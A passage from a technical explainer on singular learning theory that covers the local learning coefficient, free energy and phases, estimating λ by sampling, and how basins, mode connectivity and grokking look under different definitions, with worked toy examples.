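V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. This λ is unrelated to the strength of weight decay, which often has the same symbol. If m = 1, halving a small tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so a lower λ means a larger fraction of the good settings remains.

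At an isolated minimum with positive curvature in all N directions, the low-loss region has a width proportional to √ε in each direction, so λ = N/2. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one per direction, λ is the sum of the directions' contributions. A direction in which the loss rises like x² contributes ½, one in which it rises like x⁴ contributes ¼, and a flat direction contributes nothing.

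Every minimum on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1 has one curved and one flat direction, so λ = ½ along the whole curve. The low-loss strip has a half-width of about √ε/√(w₁² + w₂²), so it is narrower at (2, 0.5) than at (1, 1), but at both points it shrinks in proportion to √ε. The difference in width affects only the constant c, so entropic barriers can exist even where λ does not vary.

At some crossings, the multiplicity m differs from its value on the valleys that meet there, while the learning coefficient is the same. For the loss (w₁w₂)², the area with loss below ε inside the square from −1 to 1 is exactly 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The logarithm appears because m = 2 at the origin, where the two valleys cross. Elsewhere on the axes, m = 1. The learning coefficient, which is the exponent of ε, is ½ in both cases.

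### Local free energy and phases

The coefficient comes from the theory of Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every parameter setting instead of choosing one by training. After n examples, the probability density at w is proportional to φ(w)·e^(−nLₙ(w)), where φ is the density before any data and Lₙ is the average loss on the examples. The local free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of the integral of this expression over the region, so a region with lower free energy holds more of the probability.

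A rough calculation explains where λ enters:

1. The factor e^(−nL) becomes small once the loss is more than about 1/n above its minimum.
2. The integral is therefore roughly e^(−nL(w*)) times the volume V(1/n).
3. By the volume law, V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1).

Taking minus the logarithm gives

F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

The first two terms are usually enough to compare regions. Suppose region A has loss 0.01 and λ = 5, and region B has loss 0 and λ = 10. Region A has the lower free energy up to about 4,200 examples, and region B does after that. If two regions have equal loss, the one with the lower λ eventually holds more probability. *Patterning* (2026) uses this principle to predict which algorithm Bayesian learning favours among several with equal loss.

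The formula leaves out a constant that can be large. Doubling the curvature in 100 stiff directions adds 50 log 2, or about 35, to the free energy. With 50,000 examples, raising λ by 3.2 would add the same amount. So when two large networks differ only slightly in λ, the one with the lower λ may not be in the region with more probability at realistic sample sizes.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) defines phases by covering the parameter space with a finite number of closed regions. Each region's lowest point must lie in its interior, and the region is assigned that point's loss and λ. A phase transition occurs at a sample size where one region becomes more probable than another. In the paper's toy model, the main phases correspond to solutions shaped like regular polygons.

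They write that they use the word "phases" "rather loosely". The interiors of the regions have to cover the whole space, so neighbouring regions overlap and a network can belong to two phases at once. The choice of regions also isn't unique, since we could cover one branch of the hyperbola with two regions or ten, all with the same loss and the same λ. Phases are therefore well suited to comparing regions chosen in advance, but the definition alone doesn't determine whether two given networks share a basin.

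The theory also describes learning as the number of examples grows, rather than the number of training steps. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD.

### Two crossing lines

Lau and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with the loss L = w₁²w₂⁴. We can read this as the squared error of a network with one hidden unit that squares its input. The network returns w₁(w₂x)², and its only training example has input 1 and target output 0.

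The loss is zero wherever w₁ or w₂ is zero, so the minima form two crossing lines. Near (0, 1), the loss is approximately w₁², which gives λ = ½. Near (1, 0), it is approximately w₂⁴, which gives λ = ¼. The half-width of the low-loss strip is √ε in one place and the fourth root of ε in the other:

| Tolerance ε | Half-width near (0, 1) | Half-width near (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
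| 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The two points belong to one connected set of zero loss, so they share a basin under any definition based on low-loss paths, but they are different phases. With 10,000 examples, a short stretch around (1, 0) holds about ten times as much probability as an equally long stretch around (0, 1). With a million examples, it holds about 32 times as much.

A network could move from (0, 1) through the origin to (1, 0) at zero loss throughout, and λ would drop from ½ to ¼ at the origin. *Math for AI safety* describes sudden jumps in the estimated λ during training as phase transitions. On the crossing lines, such a jump happens without a loss barrier.

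Noise of equal strength in every direction would tend to push a network from (0, 1) towards the origin, because the strip around the line w₁ = 0 widens towards the crossing.

The result also depends on how large a neighbourhood we examine. A ball of radius 0.5 around (0, 1) contains only the narrow line, but a ball of radius 1.5 also contains part of the wide line, so its low-loss volume shrinks with exponent ¼. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) states that the coefficient of a region is the smallest local coefficient inside it.

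Close to the crossing, the exact λ matters only when the tolerance is tiny. At (0, 0.1), λ is still ½, but for ε = 0.0001 the strip has a half-width of 1, ten times the distance to the crossing. The strip becomes narrow compared with that distance only when ε is well below 0.000001.

### Three meanings of a shared singularity

If someone groups minima by the type of singularity they belong to, the claim that two of them share a singularity could mean any of the following:

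- **Same stretch:** we can move from one minimum to the other within the set of minima, without the local geometry changing on the way.
- **Same local geometry:** a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse turns the loss around one minimum into the loss around the other, apart from a constant.
- **Same coefficient:** the two minima have the same λ.

Two minima on the same stretch have the same local geometry, and two minima with the same local geometry have the same λ. The crossing lines show that neither implication holds in reverse:

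| Pair of minima of w₁²w₂⁴ | Same stretch | Same local geometry | Same λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (2, 0) | yes | yes | yes |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | no | yes | yes |
| (1, 0) and (0, 0) | no | no | yes |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | no | no | no |

A reflection that preserves the loss takes (1, 0) to (−1, 0), but two lines of minima cross between these points, at the origin. Only one of the lines passes through (1, 0), yet λ is ¼ and m is 1 at both (1, 0) and the origin.

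Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth change of coordinates leaves λ and m unchanged. Such a change scales small volumes by a factor between two positive constants, so it can alter c but not the rate at which the volume shrinks. Two minima with different λ must therefore have different local geometry. Unlike λ, gradient-flow basins and straight-line barriers depend on the coordinates.

We can conclude much less from equal values of λ. All the minima on both branches of the hyperbola have λ = ½ and the same local geometry, but every path between the branches must rise to a loss of 1. Minima of very different shapes can also have the same coefficient. The isolated minimum of w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ has λ = ½ and m = 1, as does a point on a smooth valley floor in the plane.

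Graziani's (2026) *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* gives examples in networks with polynomial activations. The set of functions such a network can compute may cross itself at a function produced by several unrelated groups of parameter settings. Graziani proves that λ has its ordinary value there if, at each of those settings, small parameter changes can alter the function in as many independent ways as usual. When they can alter it in fewer ways, λ is lower.

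A lower λ also doesn't necessarily mean a simpler function. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 that outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function such as the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. The setting that gives f₁ has λ = ½, but the one that gives the lookup table has λ = 1/16. λ measures how precisely this particular model's parameters must be set to produce a function.

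### Estimating λ at a checkpoint

We cannot measure V(ε) directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead sample parameter settings near a checkpoint w*, with probability density proportional to

exp(−τLₙ(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²)

The first term favours low loss, and the second keeps the samples close to w*. Lau and colleagues set τ = n/log n. The estimate is τ times the amount by which the average loss of the samples exceeds the loss at w*.

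To see why this works, suppose V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ. The volume of settings with excess loss near e is then proportional to e^(λ−1). Weighting each setting by exp(−τe) gives an average excess loss of λ/τ, and multiplying by τ gives λ.

The samples come from a noisy version of SGD called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step follows the gradient on a random batch, pulls the parameters slightly back towards w*, and adds random noise. In their main experiments, Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of the steps to let the loss level off.

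In linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, the method's estimates closely matched the exact values that Aoyagi derived. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) also compared the method with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at every step. On a small ReLU network, the two methods agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

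Exact values of the local learning coefficient are much rarer for nonlinear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an existing formula covers nonsingular points of the set of optimal parameters, and derives upper bounds for singular points. Most networks in practical use have no known exact value to check an estimate against.

The method can fail badly if the checkpoint is not a minimum. With L = w², a checkpoint at w = 0.1, τ = 1,000 and a very weak pull towards the checkpoint, the sampler moves to the true minimum, and its samples have an average loss of 0.0005. The checkpoint's loss is 0.01, so the estimate is 1,000 × (0.0005 − 0.01) = −9.5 instead of the correct 0.5.

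*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) treats a negative estimate as a sign that the checkpoint is not a minimum. A smaller error may leave the estimate looking plausible. With 50,000 examples, τ is about 4,600, so the estimate falls by about 0.46 if the checkpoint's loss is only 0.0001 above that of a minimum the sampler can reach.

Lau and colleagues add that the sampler can wander from a true minimum to a separate region with lower loss. Smaller steps, shorter runs or a stronger pull can prevent this, but shorter runs may explore too little, and a very strong pull makes the samples reflect the pull instead of the loss.

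Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, encountered both problems with the language model Pythia-1B. With the usual pull, sampling moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples contained almost no information about the loss.

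Ji and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with a measure of how far a perturbed model's predictions differ from those of the checkpoint. This makes the checkpoint an exact minimum. They also kept the samples inside a region where the predictions hardly changed. This version measures how freely the parameters can vary without altering the predictions, regardless of whether those predictions are good.

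Estimates of λ can still be useful for comparing training runs. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Most runs reached a training loss close to zero. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy. This is evidence that SGD, like Bayesian learning, can favour regions with more volume. The true values of λ for these networks are unknown, so only the relative sizes of the estimates are informative.

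### Why the training loss may give every solution the same λ

The volume law can describe either the loss on a fixed training set or the average loss over all possible data. For a network that fits its training data exactly, this choice can determine whether λ differs between solutions.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) considers a network with N parameters, trained with squared error on k examples with m outputs each (m is not the multiplicity here). Let F(w) be the list of all km outputs on the training inputs when the parameters are w, and let y be the list of targets. The zero-loss set is the set of all w with F(w) = y.

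The Jacobian of F is the matrix of derivatives of these km outputs with respect to the N parameters. Musat calls a parameter setting singular if the Jacobian has less than full rank there, so small parameter changes cannot alter all the outputs independently. Musat proves that, for fixed inputs and almost every choice of targets, the zero-loss set contains no singular points. The theorem requires N to be at least km and F to have continuous derivatives up to order N − km + 1.

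A list of targets causes trouble only if it equals the network's outputs at some singular setting. The Morse–Sard theorem implies that the set of all such outputs has zero volume in the space of possible targets.

The network that produced the crossing lines outputs w₁w₂² on the training example, and the derivatives of this output are w₂² and 2w₁w₂. Both derivatives are zero only when w₂ = 0, where the output is 0, so only a target of 0 produces singular points. With any other target, the minima form smooth curves and λ is ½ at every point on them.

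*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) proves an earlier version of this result, that the zero-loss set of a smooth network is a smooth surface, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks* (Chen, 2025) gives conditions under which typical training data produce a Jacobian of full rank.

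The value of λ follows directly. At a zero-loss setting with Jacobian J, the Hessian of the squared loss is 2JᵀJ, which has rank km if J has full rank. The loss therefore curves upward in km directions and is flat along the other N − km, so

λ = km/2

This holds everywhere on the zero-loss set, so a network that has memorized its training examples has the same λ as one that has learned the general rule, if both fit the examples exactly. For 50,000 examples with ten outputs, λ is 250,000 for both.

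The theorem does not cover every kind of training. ReLU networks are only piecewise smooth. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, generally approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit, so there is no zero-loss set to analyse. Weight decay changes the loss, and on the hyperbola a small amount of it leaves two isolated minima, each with λ = 1 instead of ½.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) nevertheless assign different coefficients λ to memorizing and generalizing solutions for a fixed training set. They study networks that square the inputs to their hidden units and learn addition modulo p. In their account, a network groks when it moves from a basin with a higher λ to one with a lower λ.

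Cullen and colleagues' formulas do not establish this difference. The formula for memorizing networks treats the first layer as frozen and counts only directions in the second, while the formula for generalizing networks counts directions in both, so the two values belong to different parameter spaces. In one of their experimental settings, with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give at most 27,136 for memorization and 80,896 for generalization, the reverse of the claimed order. They note that the second value is lower if the trained network effectively uses fewer distinct units. The network would have to use 343 or fewer for that value to fall below 27,136.

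### Switching to the population loss

The population loss is the average loss over all the data the network could encounter. Furman and Lau define λ with this loss because the training loss depends on which examples are in the sample. With this definition, the expected excess loss on new data in Bayesian learning is approximately λ/n for large n.

The population loss does separate memorizing from generalizing solutions, but often without any help from λ. Take again the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained only to return 1 for the input (1, 1). Suppose that the true rule is to average the two inputs, and that the inputs vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1. The two losses are

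training loss = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

population loss = (w₁ − ½)² + (w₂ − ½)²

On the training loss, (1, 0) and (½, ½) are both minima with λ = ½. On the population loss, (½, ½) is the only minimum, with λ = 1. The setting (1, 0) has a population loss of 0.5 and is not a minimum, so the volume law gives it no coefficient, and the two solutions differ in population loss rather than in λ. Comparing coefficients makes sense only if both networks are at least local minima of the population loss.

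### Targets that follow a rule

Musat's theorem covers almost every list of targets, but the targets in a real task are not chosen at random. If a simple rule produces them, they could be among the exceptions. For example, the target 0 is an exception for the network that returns w₁w₂², and the minima for that target have different coefficients.

Exceptional targets can raise λ as well as lower it. If a model with three parameters outputs w₁² + w₂² + w₃² and the target is 1, the minima form a sphere with λ = ½. If the target is 0, the only minimum is the origin, and the region with loss below ε is a ball of radius ε^(1/4). Its volume is proportional to ε^(3/4), so λ = ¾.

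However, targets that follow a rule do not guarantee singular points. For the ReLU network that learns |x| from the inputs 1 and −1, λ equals km/2 = 1 at every zero-loss setting. Fitting each example requires a unit that is active on that input and inactive on the other, so the two outputs can always vary independently.

Researchers who claim that two perfectly fitted networks have different coefficients on the training loss should therefore show that the Jacobian loses rank at one of them. A lower rank caused by repeated examples is not evidence, because those examples lower the rank everywhere. For instance, if a network always treats a + b and b + a identically, the two examples impose only one set of equations.

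### Estimates at finite resolution

A tiny change in the targets can change the exact λ while leaving the low-loss region almost the same. If the target for w₁w₂² is 0.001 instead of 0, the crossing disappears and λ becomes ½ everywhere. But the loss at the origin is only 0.000001, so at a tolerance of 0.0001 the low-loss region still includes the origin, and its half-width near w₁ = 1 grows only from 0.1 to 0.105.

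Sampling has a finite resolution of this kind. Ji and colleagues give a formula for a quadratic loss with curvatures μ₁, μ₂, and so on. In terms of the strength γ of the pull towards the checkpoint, the estimate is

½ · Σ μᵢ/(μᵢ + γ/τ)

A direction with curvature far above γ/τ adds about ½ to the estimate, and one with curvature far below γ/τ adds almost nothing. For three directions with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01, the exact coefficient λ is 1.5, but the estimate is 1.00 if γ/τ = 0.1 and 1.45 if γ/τ = 0.001. Two networks with the same exact coefficient can therefore have different estimates if one has more directions of weak curvature.

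Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, describe τ as a dial that sets the resolution. They argue that estimates for language models reflect a simplified version of the data that leaves out the weaker statistical patterns. This could explain why the method often gives sensible results for checkpoints that are probably not minima of the population loss, since a checkpoint may be close to a minimum for the patterns the model has already learned.

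Their proof needs strong assumptions. For experiments on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, they report τ = 10 and γ = 300. With these values, the theorem applies only if the curvature is below 30 in every direction, but they cite a largest curvature of about 150 for a trained ResNet. By the formula of Ji and colleagues, a direction with curvature below 30 contributes less than half of its full value, so the theorem covers only cases in which the pull towards the checkpoint outweighs the loss in every direction.

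At finite resolution, λ estimated from training data can change during grokking even if the exact coefficient stays at km/2. Such a change is evidence that the curvature changed at the scale of the sampling, but it does not establish that the type of singularity changed. Researchers could test for a change in type by repeating the estimate with larger values of τ, keeping the samples near the checkpoint, and checking whether the difference between the two networks persists.

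## Basins as sets of networks that compute the same thing

Networks with the same local learning coefficient can compute different functions, and a high barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function. If we care about the computation, we could define a basin as a set of parameter settings that implement the same algorithm. We would then need a rule for when two settings implement the same algorithm. The weakest candidate is that they give the same outputs on the training data.

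### Equal outputs on the training data

Suppose a network has N parameters and a single output, and is trained on k examples. The parameter settings that produce one particular list of outputs on those examples form a behaviour manifold. With squared error, the zero-loss set is the behaviour manifold whose outputs equal the targets.

The dimension of this set depends on the behavioural gradients, the rows of the Jacobian. Each row contains the derivatives of the network's output on one example with respect to the parameters.

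1. A small move leaves one output unchanged, to first order, only if it is perpendicular to that example's gradient.
2. A move along the manifold leaves every output unchanged, so it must be perpendicular to all k gradients.
3. If the gradients span r dimensions, only N − r perpendicular directions remain, so the manifold has at most N − r dimensions.
4. If the gradients are linearly independent, the dimension is the usual N − k. It can be higher only if some gradients are combinations of others.

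With squared error, dependent gradients also lower the Hessian's rank at zero loss, which adds flat directions.

The gradients for different inputs can become linearly dependent when a network discards information. If a hidden layer has the same activations for m inputs, their gradients can differ only in the parameters before that layer. If there are fewer than m − 1 of those parameters, the m gradients must be linearly dependent. This suggests that a network should lie in a flatter region with more dimensions if it produces the same activations for inputs that differ only in irrelevant ways.

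For example, a·ReLU(ux) + b can be trained to return 1 for the inputs −1 and −2. With three parameters and two examples, N − k = 1. If u is positive, the unit outputs 0 for both inputs, and both gradients are (0, 0, 1) in the order a, u, b. Any value of a then fits the data as long as b = 1, so this part of the zero-loss set is two-dimensional. If u is negative, the unit's outputs for the two inputs differ, so fitting both requires a = 0 and b = 1. Only u can then vary, so this part is one-dimensional.

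However, the larger part contains networks that implement different algorithms. With u = 1 and b = 1, the network returns 1 for every input if a = 0, but 1 + 5x for positive inputs if a = 5.

### What dependent gradients do not establish

The dimension count for independent gradients is a standard result called the submersion theorem. It holds for any smooth function, so by itself it uses nothing specific to neural networks. If the gradients are dependent, the theorem no longer applies, and the set may not even be a manifold. The following outputs have two parameters and one training example, so the usual dimension is 1. All have zero gradient at the origin:

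| Output | Settings where the output is 0 |
|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | a single point |
| w₁² | a line |
| w₁w₂ | two crossing lines |

Dependent gradients therefore allow the set of solutions to be larger, but do not guarantee that it is. Gradients can also be dependent without the network discarding information, unless we define discarding information as having dependent gradients, which would make the explanation circular.

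The link between behavioural gradients and the Hessian holds at zero loss, but can fail at a minimum where some error remains. For example, if the output is w² + 1 and the target is 0, the loss (w² + 1)² has its minimum at w = 0. The behavioural gradient is zero there, but the curvature of the loss is 4.

The argument also assumes that the network has more parameters than training outputs. Large datasets often have more outputs than the network has parameters, and a typical behaviour manifold may then contain only one parameter setting and its symmetric copies.

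### Two algorithms in one descent

The forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* disputes a common picture of grokking. In that picture, a network learning modular addition settles into a basin for memorization, then drifts along the bottom until it by chance reaches a path to the general algorithm.

The post cites work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on the network's circuits, the parts that carry out particular steps of a computation. The circuits for the general algorithm begin to form near the start of training, while memorization still determines almost all of the output. These circuits are nearly correct by the time the test loss noticeably changes. The post concludes that one descent builds both algorithms, but leaves open whether this holds for networks with fewer spare parameters.

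It suggests imagining two basins added together. To make this concrete, let u and v measure how complete two circuits are, from 0 to 1, and let

L = (1 − u)² + 0.01(1 − v)²

Gradient flow from u = v = 0 improves both circuits from the start. By time 3, the loss has fallen by 99%, with u at 0.998 and v at 0.06. v keeps growing and passes 0.9 at about time 115. Most of the fall in loss comes from u's circuit, even though the landscape is a single bowl.

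A commenter replied that the post's evidence does not count against basins for algorithms. In the commenter's definition, two points share a basin only if the network's internal symmetries can turn one into the other. The two networks must therefore have the same intermediate representations as well as the same training outputs. Adding or removing any piece of circuitry puts the network in a new basin, so it passes through "dozens of different basins or more" after the training loss flattens and before grokking.

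Another participant asked whether the published training curves contradicted this. The commenter said they did not, because the network builds or removes circuitry throughout the run.

Both sides accept that the general circuits form gradually alongside memorization and later take over the output. They disagree mainly about what to call a basin. In the post, a basin is a region visible in the loss, whereas in the reply it is a set of networks that perform the same computation. A training run down the bowl above stays in one basin by the post's definition, but enters a new one by the commenter's definition whenever a circuit gains another piece.

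The commenter also claims that the network ends in the largest basin, with the lowest learning coefficient, but this does not follow from the definition. By Musat's theorem, exact solutions of a smooth network usually have the same learning coefficient on the squared training loss, so the claim would have to be about the population loss or estimates at finite resolution.

### Which networks do symmetries relate?

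*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) surveys the symmetries that give many parameter settings the same function. Defining basins by these symmetries can group networks very differently than defining them by the shape of the loss landscape. On the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, multiplying w₁ and dividing w₂ by the same positive or negative number can turn any minimum into any other. Both branches therefore belong to one basin, although every path between them rises to a loss of 1. In the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ trained to return 1 for the input (1, 1), every minimum computes a different function, so each is its own basin, although they all lie on one straight line of zero loss.

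Spare units complicate the comparison. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) credits Sussmann with showing in 1992 that the function of a minimal-width network determines its weights, apart from reordering of units and changes of sign. For wider networks with one hidden layer, Şimşek and colleagues describe how to remove the spare units. They delete any unit with zero outgoing weights, merge units with identical incoming weights by adding their outgoing weights, and repeat until neither step applies.

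We can then put two networks in the same class if they reduce to the same smaller network, apart from the order of its units. By this rule, the whole seven-move path that swaps two units of the |x| network stays in one class. If we instead counted every active hidden unit as circuitry, the path would add and remove a piece.

Deeper networks can also compute the same function through different intermediate steps. Ainsworth and colleagues hand-built two networks that label points the same way but check the coordinates in opposite orders. A definition based on the labels groups these networks together, while the commenter's definition separates them.

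### Clusters of fine-tuned language models

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* provides evidence that straight-line barriers can reflect differences in computation. The paper compares copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data with only the random seed changed. The seed set the data order and the initial weights of the final classification layer.

One task was to predict whether one sentence follows from another. A network that only compares words may wrongly predict that "The dog scared the cat" implies "The dog was scared by the cat". The researchers used a diagnostic set of such cases to find the five networks that relied least on shared words and the five that relied on them most. On ordinary test data, the loss stayed low along lines between networks in the same group but rose along lines between networks in different groups.

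The clusters are based on the convexity gap between each pair of networks, which is the highest barrier on any part of the line between them. A network's position relative to the clusters predicted its diagnostic accuracy much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. Networks in one cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the other treated sentences more like unordered collections of words.

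Networks fine-tuned on a duplicate-question task also formed clusters that matched their performance on a diagnostic set. As fine-tuning continued, networks near the middle of a cluster moved closer to its centre, while some poorly generalizing networks near the boundary moved towards the other cluster.

The division between clusters is not perfectly sharp, because networks near a boundary behave a little like those on the other side. Plain distance between weights also gave similar clusters, so measuring the barriers may add little information. When the researchers tried aligning the units within each attention head, the original order was already the best match they found. Reordering is therefore unlikely to merge the clusters, though the search could have missed a better order.

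Networks in the same region can still differ in what they have learned. Lion and colleagues conjecture that any basin contains at least part of the knowledge found in other basins, although this knowledge is hard to extract without training on the predictions of networks from those basins.

### Networks that rely on different cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) treat two networks as computing the same thing, or being mechanistically similar, if they are invariant to the same input changes from a chosen list. A network is invariant to a change, such as replacing the background of an image, if the change does not raise its loss.

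Lubana and colleagues added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that depended on the correct label. Networks trained with the box learned to rely on it, while networks trained without it used the image itself. Moving the box at random sharply reduced the accuracy of the networks that relied on it but did not affect the others. They found curved paths of high accuracy between the two kinds of ResNet-18, but no straight ones, even after reordering units. The curved paths did not preserve accuracy on images with altered cues, so the networks along them did not share a mechanism.

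In the forum discussion, one participant cited this paper and the BERT study as evidence that networks share a basin if and only if they generalize similarly. Another pointed out that the evidence concerns straight-line paths. The curved paths connect mechanistically different networks, so those networks share a basin under path connectivity.

Lubana and colleagues also tested whether creating a barrier would change the mechanism. They trained networks with the box on 60% of the images, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it. One method added a term that pushed up the loss on the line back to the original network, and another that matched internal representations of images with and without the box. The table gives the resulting accuracy:

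| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with both terms |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box matching the label | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Matching box, unrelated image | 83.4% | 8.75% |

Ordinary fine-tuning left the networks dependent on the box, while the new method nearly eliminated this dependence. The barrier term alone brought accuracy to 69.4% with a matching box and 68.8% with a random one. On another dataset, using only this term could make networks avoid the answer the cue indicated. So a barrier can force a network to change its mechanism without ensuring that the new mechanism is useful.

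Based on such results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks are mechanistically dissimilar if they cannot be linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries. They prove this only for a simplified task and networks with one hidden layer. If the conjecture covered hand-set weights and allowed only reordering, the two networks of Ainsworth and colleagues would be a counterexample, because each depends on both coordinates but no reordering removes the barrier between them.

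The converse is false, as Lubana and colleagues acknowledge. In the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a straight line of zero loss joins (1, 0), which ignores x₂, to (0, 1), which ignores x₁.

### The disputed proof

Lubana and colleagues also state that, with enough spare parameters, a continuous low-loss path joins any two mechanistically dissimilar minimizers. They write that one extra unit per layer is enough. Their proof relies on the theorem of Şimşek and colleagues, but a commenter in the forum discussion objected that this theorem assumes a unique solution apart from reordering, which leaves no mechanistically different solutions to connect.

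The objection to this part of the proof is sound. A wider network can have other solutions on a finite dataset, but the theorem does not show that they belong to the connected set. The stronger result for unlimited data does not answer the objection, because every perfect solution then computes the same function.

The commenter partly withdrew the objection after noticing that the proof also cites Nguyen's 2019 theorem. That theorem covers different solutions, but only in much wider networks. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* calls Nguyen's requirement mild, but it calls for far more than one extra unit per layer. The proposition therefore holds for sufficiently wide networks of the kind Nguyen studied, but the evidence for ResNet-18 comes from the paths found in experiments.

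### When has the computation changed?

The answer depends on the criterion, even along one straight line of zero loss. In the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, consider the minima (a, 1 − a) as a falls from 1 to 0. This gradually replaces a rule that copies x₁ with one that copies x₂:

| Criterion for the same computation | Classes along the line |
|---|---|
| Same output on the training example | one |
| Invariant to changes in the same inputs | three: the two ends and everything between |
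| Same function on all inputs | a new class at every point |

Under the strictest criterion, almost every training step moves the network to a different basin. Any step that changes the training loss must change at least one training output. Symmetries preserve the function, so no symmetry can relate the networks before and after such a step. A run of 20,000 steps could pass through nearly 20,000 basins. To count dozens instead, we would need a rule for when a gradual change in the weights completes a new piece of circuitry, and the commenter does not give one.

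Allowing small differences between networks reduces the number of changes, but the relation may then no longer be transitive. Lubana and colleagues' definition avoids this if we use a fixed cutoff to decide whether each network is invariant to each change, and compare the resulting lists. With m possible changes, there are at most 2^m classes. The classes depend on which changes we test. For example, two networks that ignore the box may count as the same even if one relies on colour and the other on shape, until we add a test that changes the colour.

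## Grokking judged by each definition

Grokking can occur in a model with only two weights and one training example. Musat trained the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on the single example 1 + 1 = 2, with input (1, 1) and target 2. The test was whether the model could also add other pairs of numbers, which requires the weights (1, 1). Training started from the weights (−1, 1).

Let κ be the strength of weight decay, since λ will stand for the local learning coefficient. The total loss is

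(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + κ(w₁² + w₂²)

Gradient flow acts separately on the sum s = w₁ + w₂ and the difference d = w₁ − w₂:

ds/dt = −4(s − 2) − 2κs

dd/dt = −2κd

The sum settles at 4/(2 + κ) at rate 4 + 2κ, while the difference shrinks to zero at rate 2κ. With κ = 0.01, the sum settles about 200 times faster. The table follows this run, with test loss averaged over independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1:

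| Time | w₁ | w₂ | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 1.96 | 0.0001 | 1.85 |
| 35 | 0.50 | 1.49 | 0.0001 | 0.49 |
| 115 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

The model fits its example near (0, 2), where it doubles x₂, and weight decay then moves it along the zero-loss line to (1, 1). In Musat's runs, the training loss became very low after about 10 steps, but the test loss took a few hundred steps to do so. Stronger weight decay shortened the delay and left a higher training loss. By the equations above, the final training loss is 0.0001 for κ = 0.01 and 0.033 for κ = 0.2.

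### Did the two-weight model change basin?

Every point on the straight segment from (0, 2) to (1, 1) has zero training loss, so the straight-line barrier is 0 and the two solutions share a basin at any tolerance. The model has no hidden units to reorder, so the aligned barrier is also 0. The two solutions also share a basin under path connectivity at every loss level, because the segment connects them.

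They also belong to the same phase, because each minimum on the line has one curved and one flat direction, which gives λ = ½. The curvature across the valley is 4 everywhere, so there is no entropic barrier. The test loss would not separate them either, because it is a convex bowl centred on (1, 1) and falls steadily along the segment.

The computation changes between (0, 2) and (1, 1) by any criterion stricter than equal output on the training example, because the model's output depends on x₁ at (1, 1) but not at (0, 2).

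Under the textbook definition, whether the run changes basins depends on which loss we use. With the training loss alone, each point on the line has its own basin, so weight decay carries the run through infinitely many of them. But adding weight decay to the loss removes the flat valley. The total loss has curvature 2κ along the old valley floor and 4 + 2κ across it, with a single minimum at about (0.995, 0.995) when κ = 0.01. Every starting point flows to that minimum, so the whole plane is one basin.

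The total loss is 0.04 at (0, 2) and 0.0199 at the true minimum, and a downhill path connects the two points, so (0, 2) is not a minimum of the total loss. The model generalizes late because the slope along the valley is gentle, not because it has to escape a memorizing basin.

### Norm reduction along the set of minima

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that the same two stages occur for a broad class of losses. They study gradient flow with weak weight decay,

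dw/dt = −∇L(w) − κw

and describe what happens as κ approaches zero:

1. Over any fixed length of time, the run follows gradient flow without weight decay, which converges to a point on a connected set of minima.
2. At times of order 1/κ, the run drifts along this set. Weight decay pulls all the weights towards zero, the training loss cancels the part of the pull that would leave the set, and the remaining part moves the network in the flat directions.
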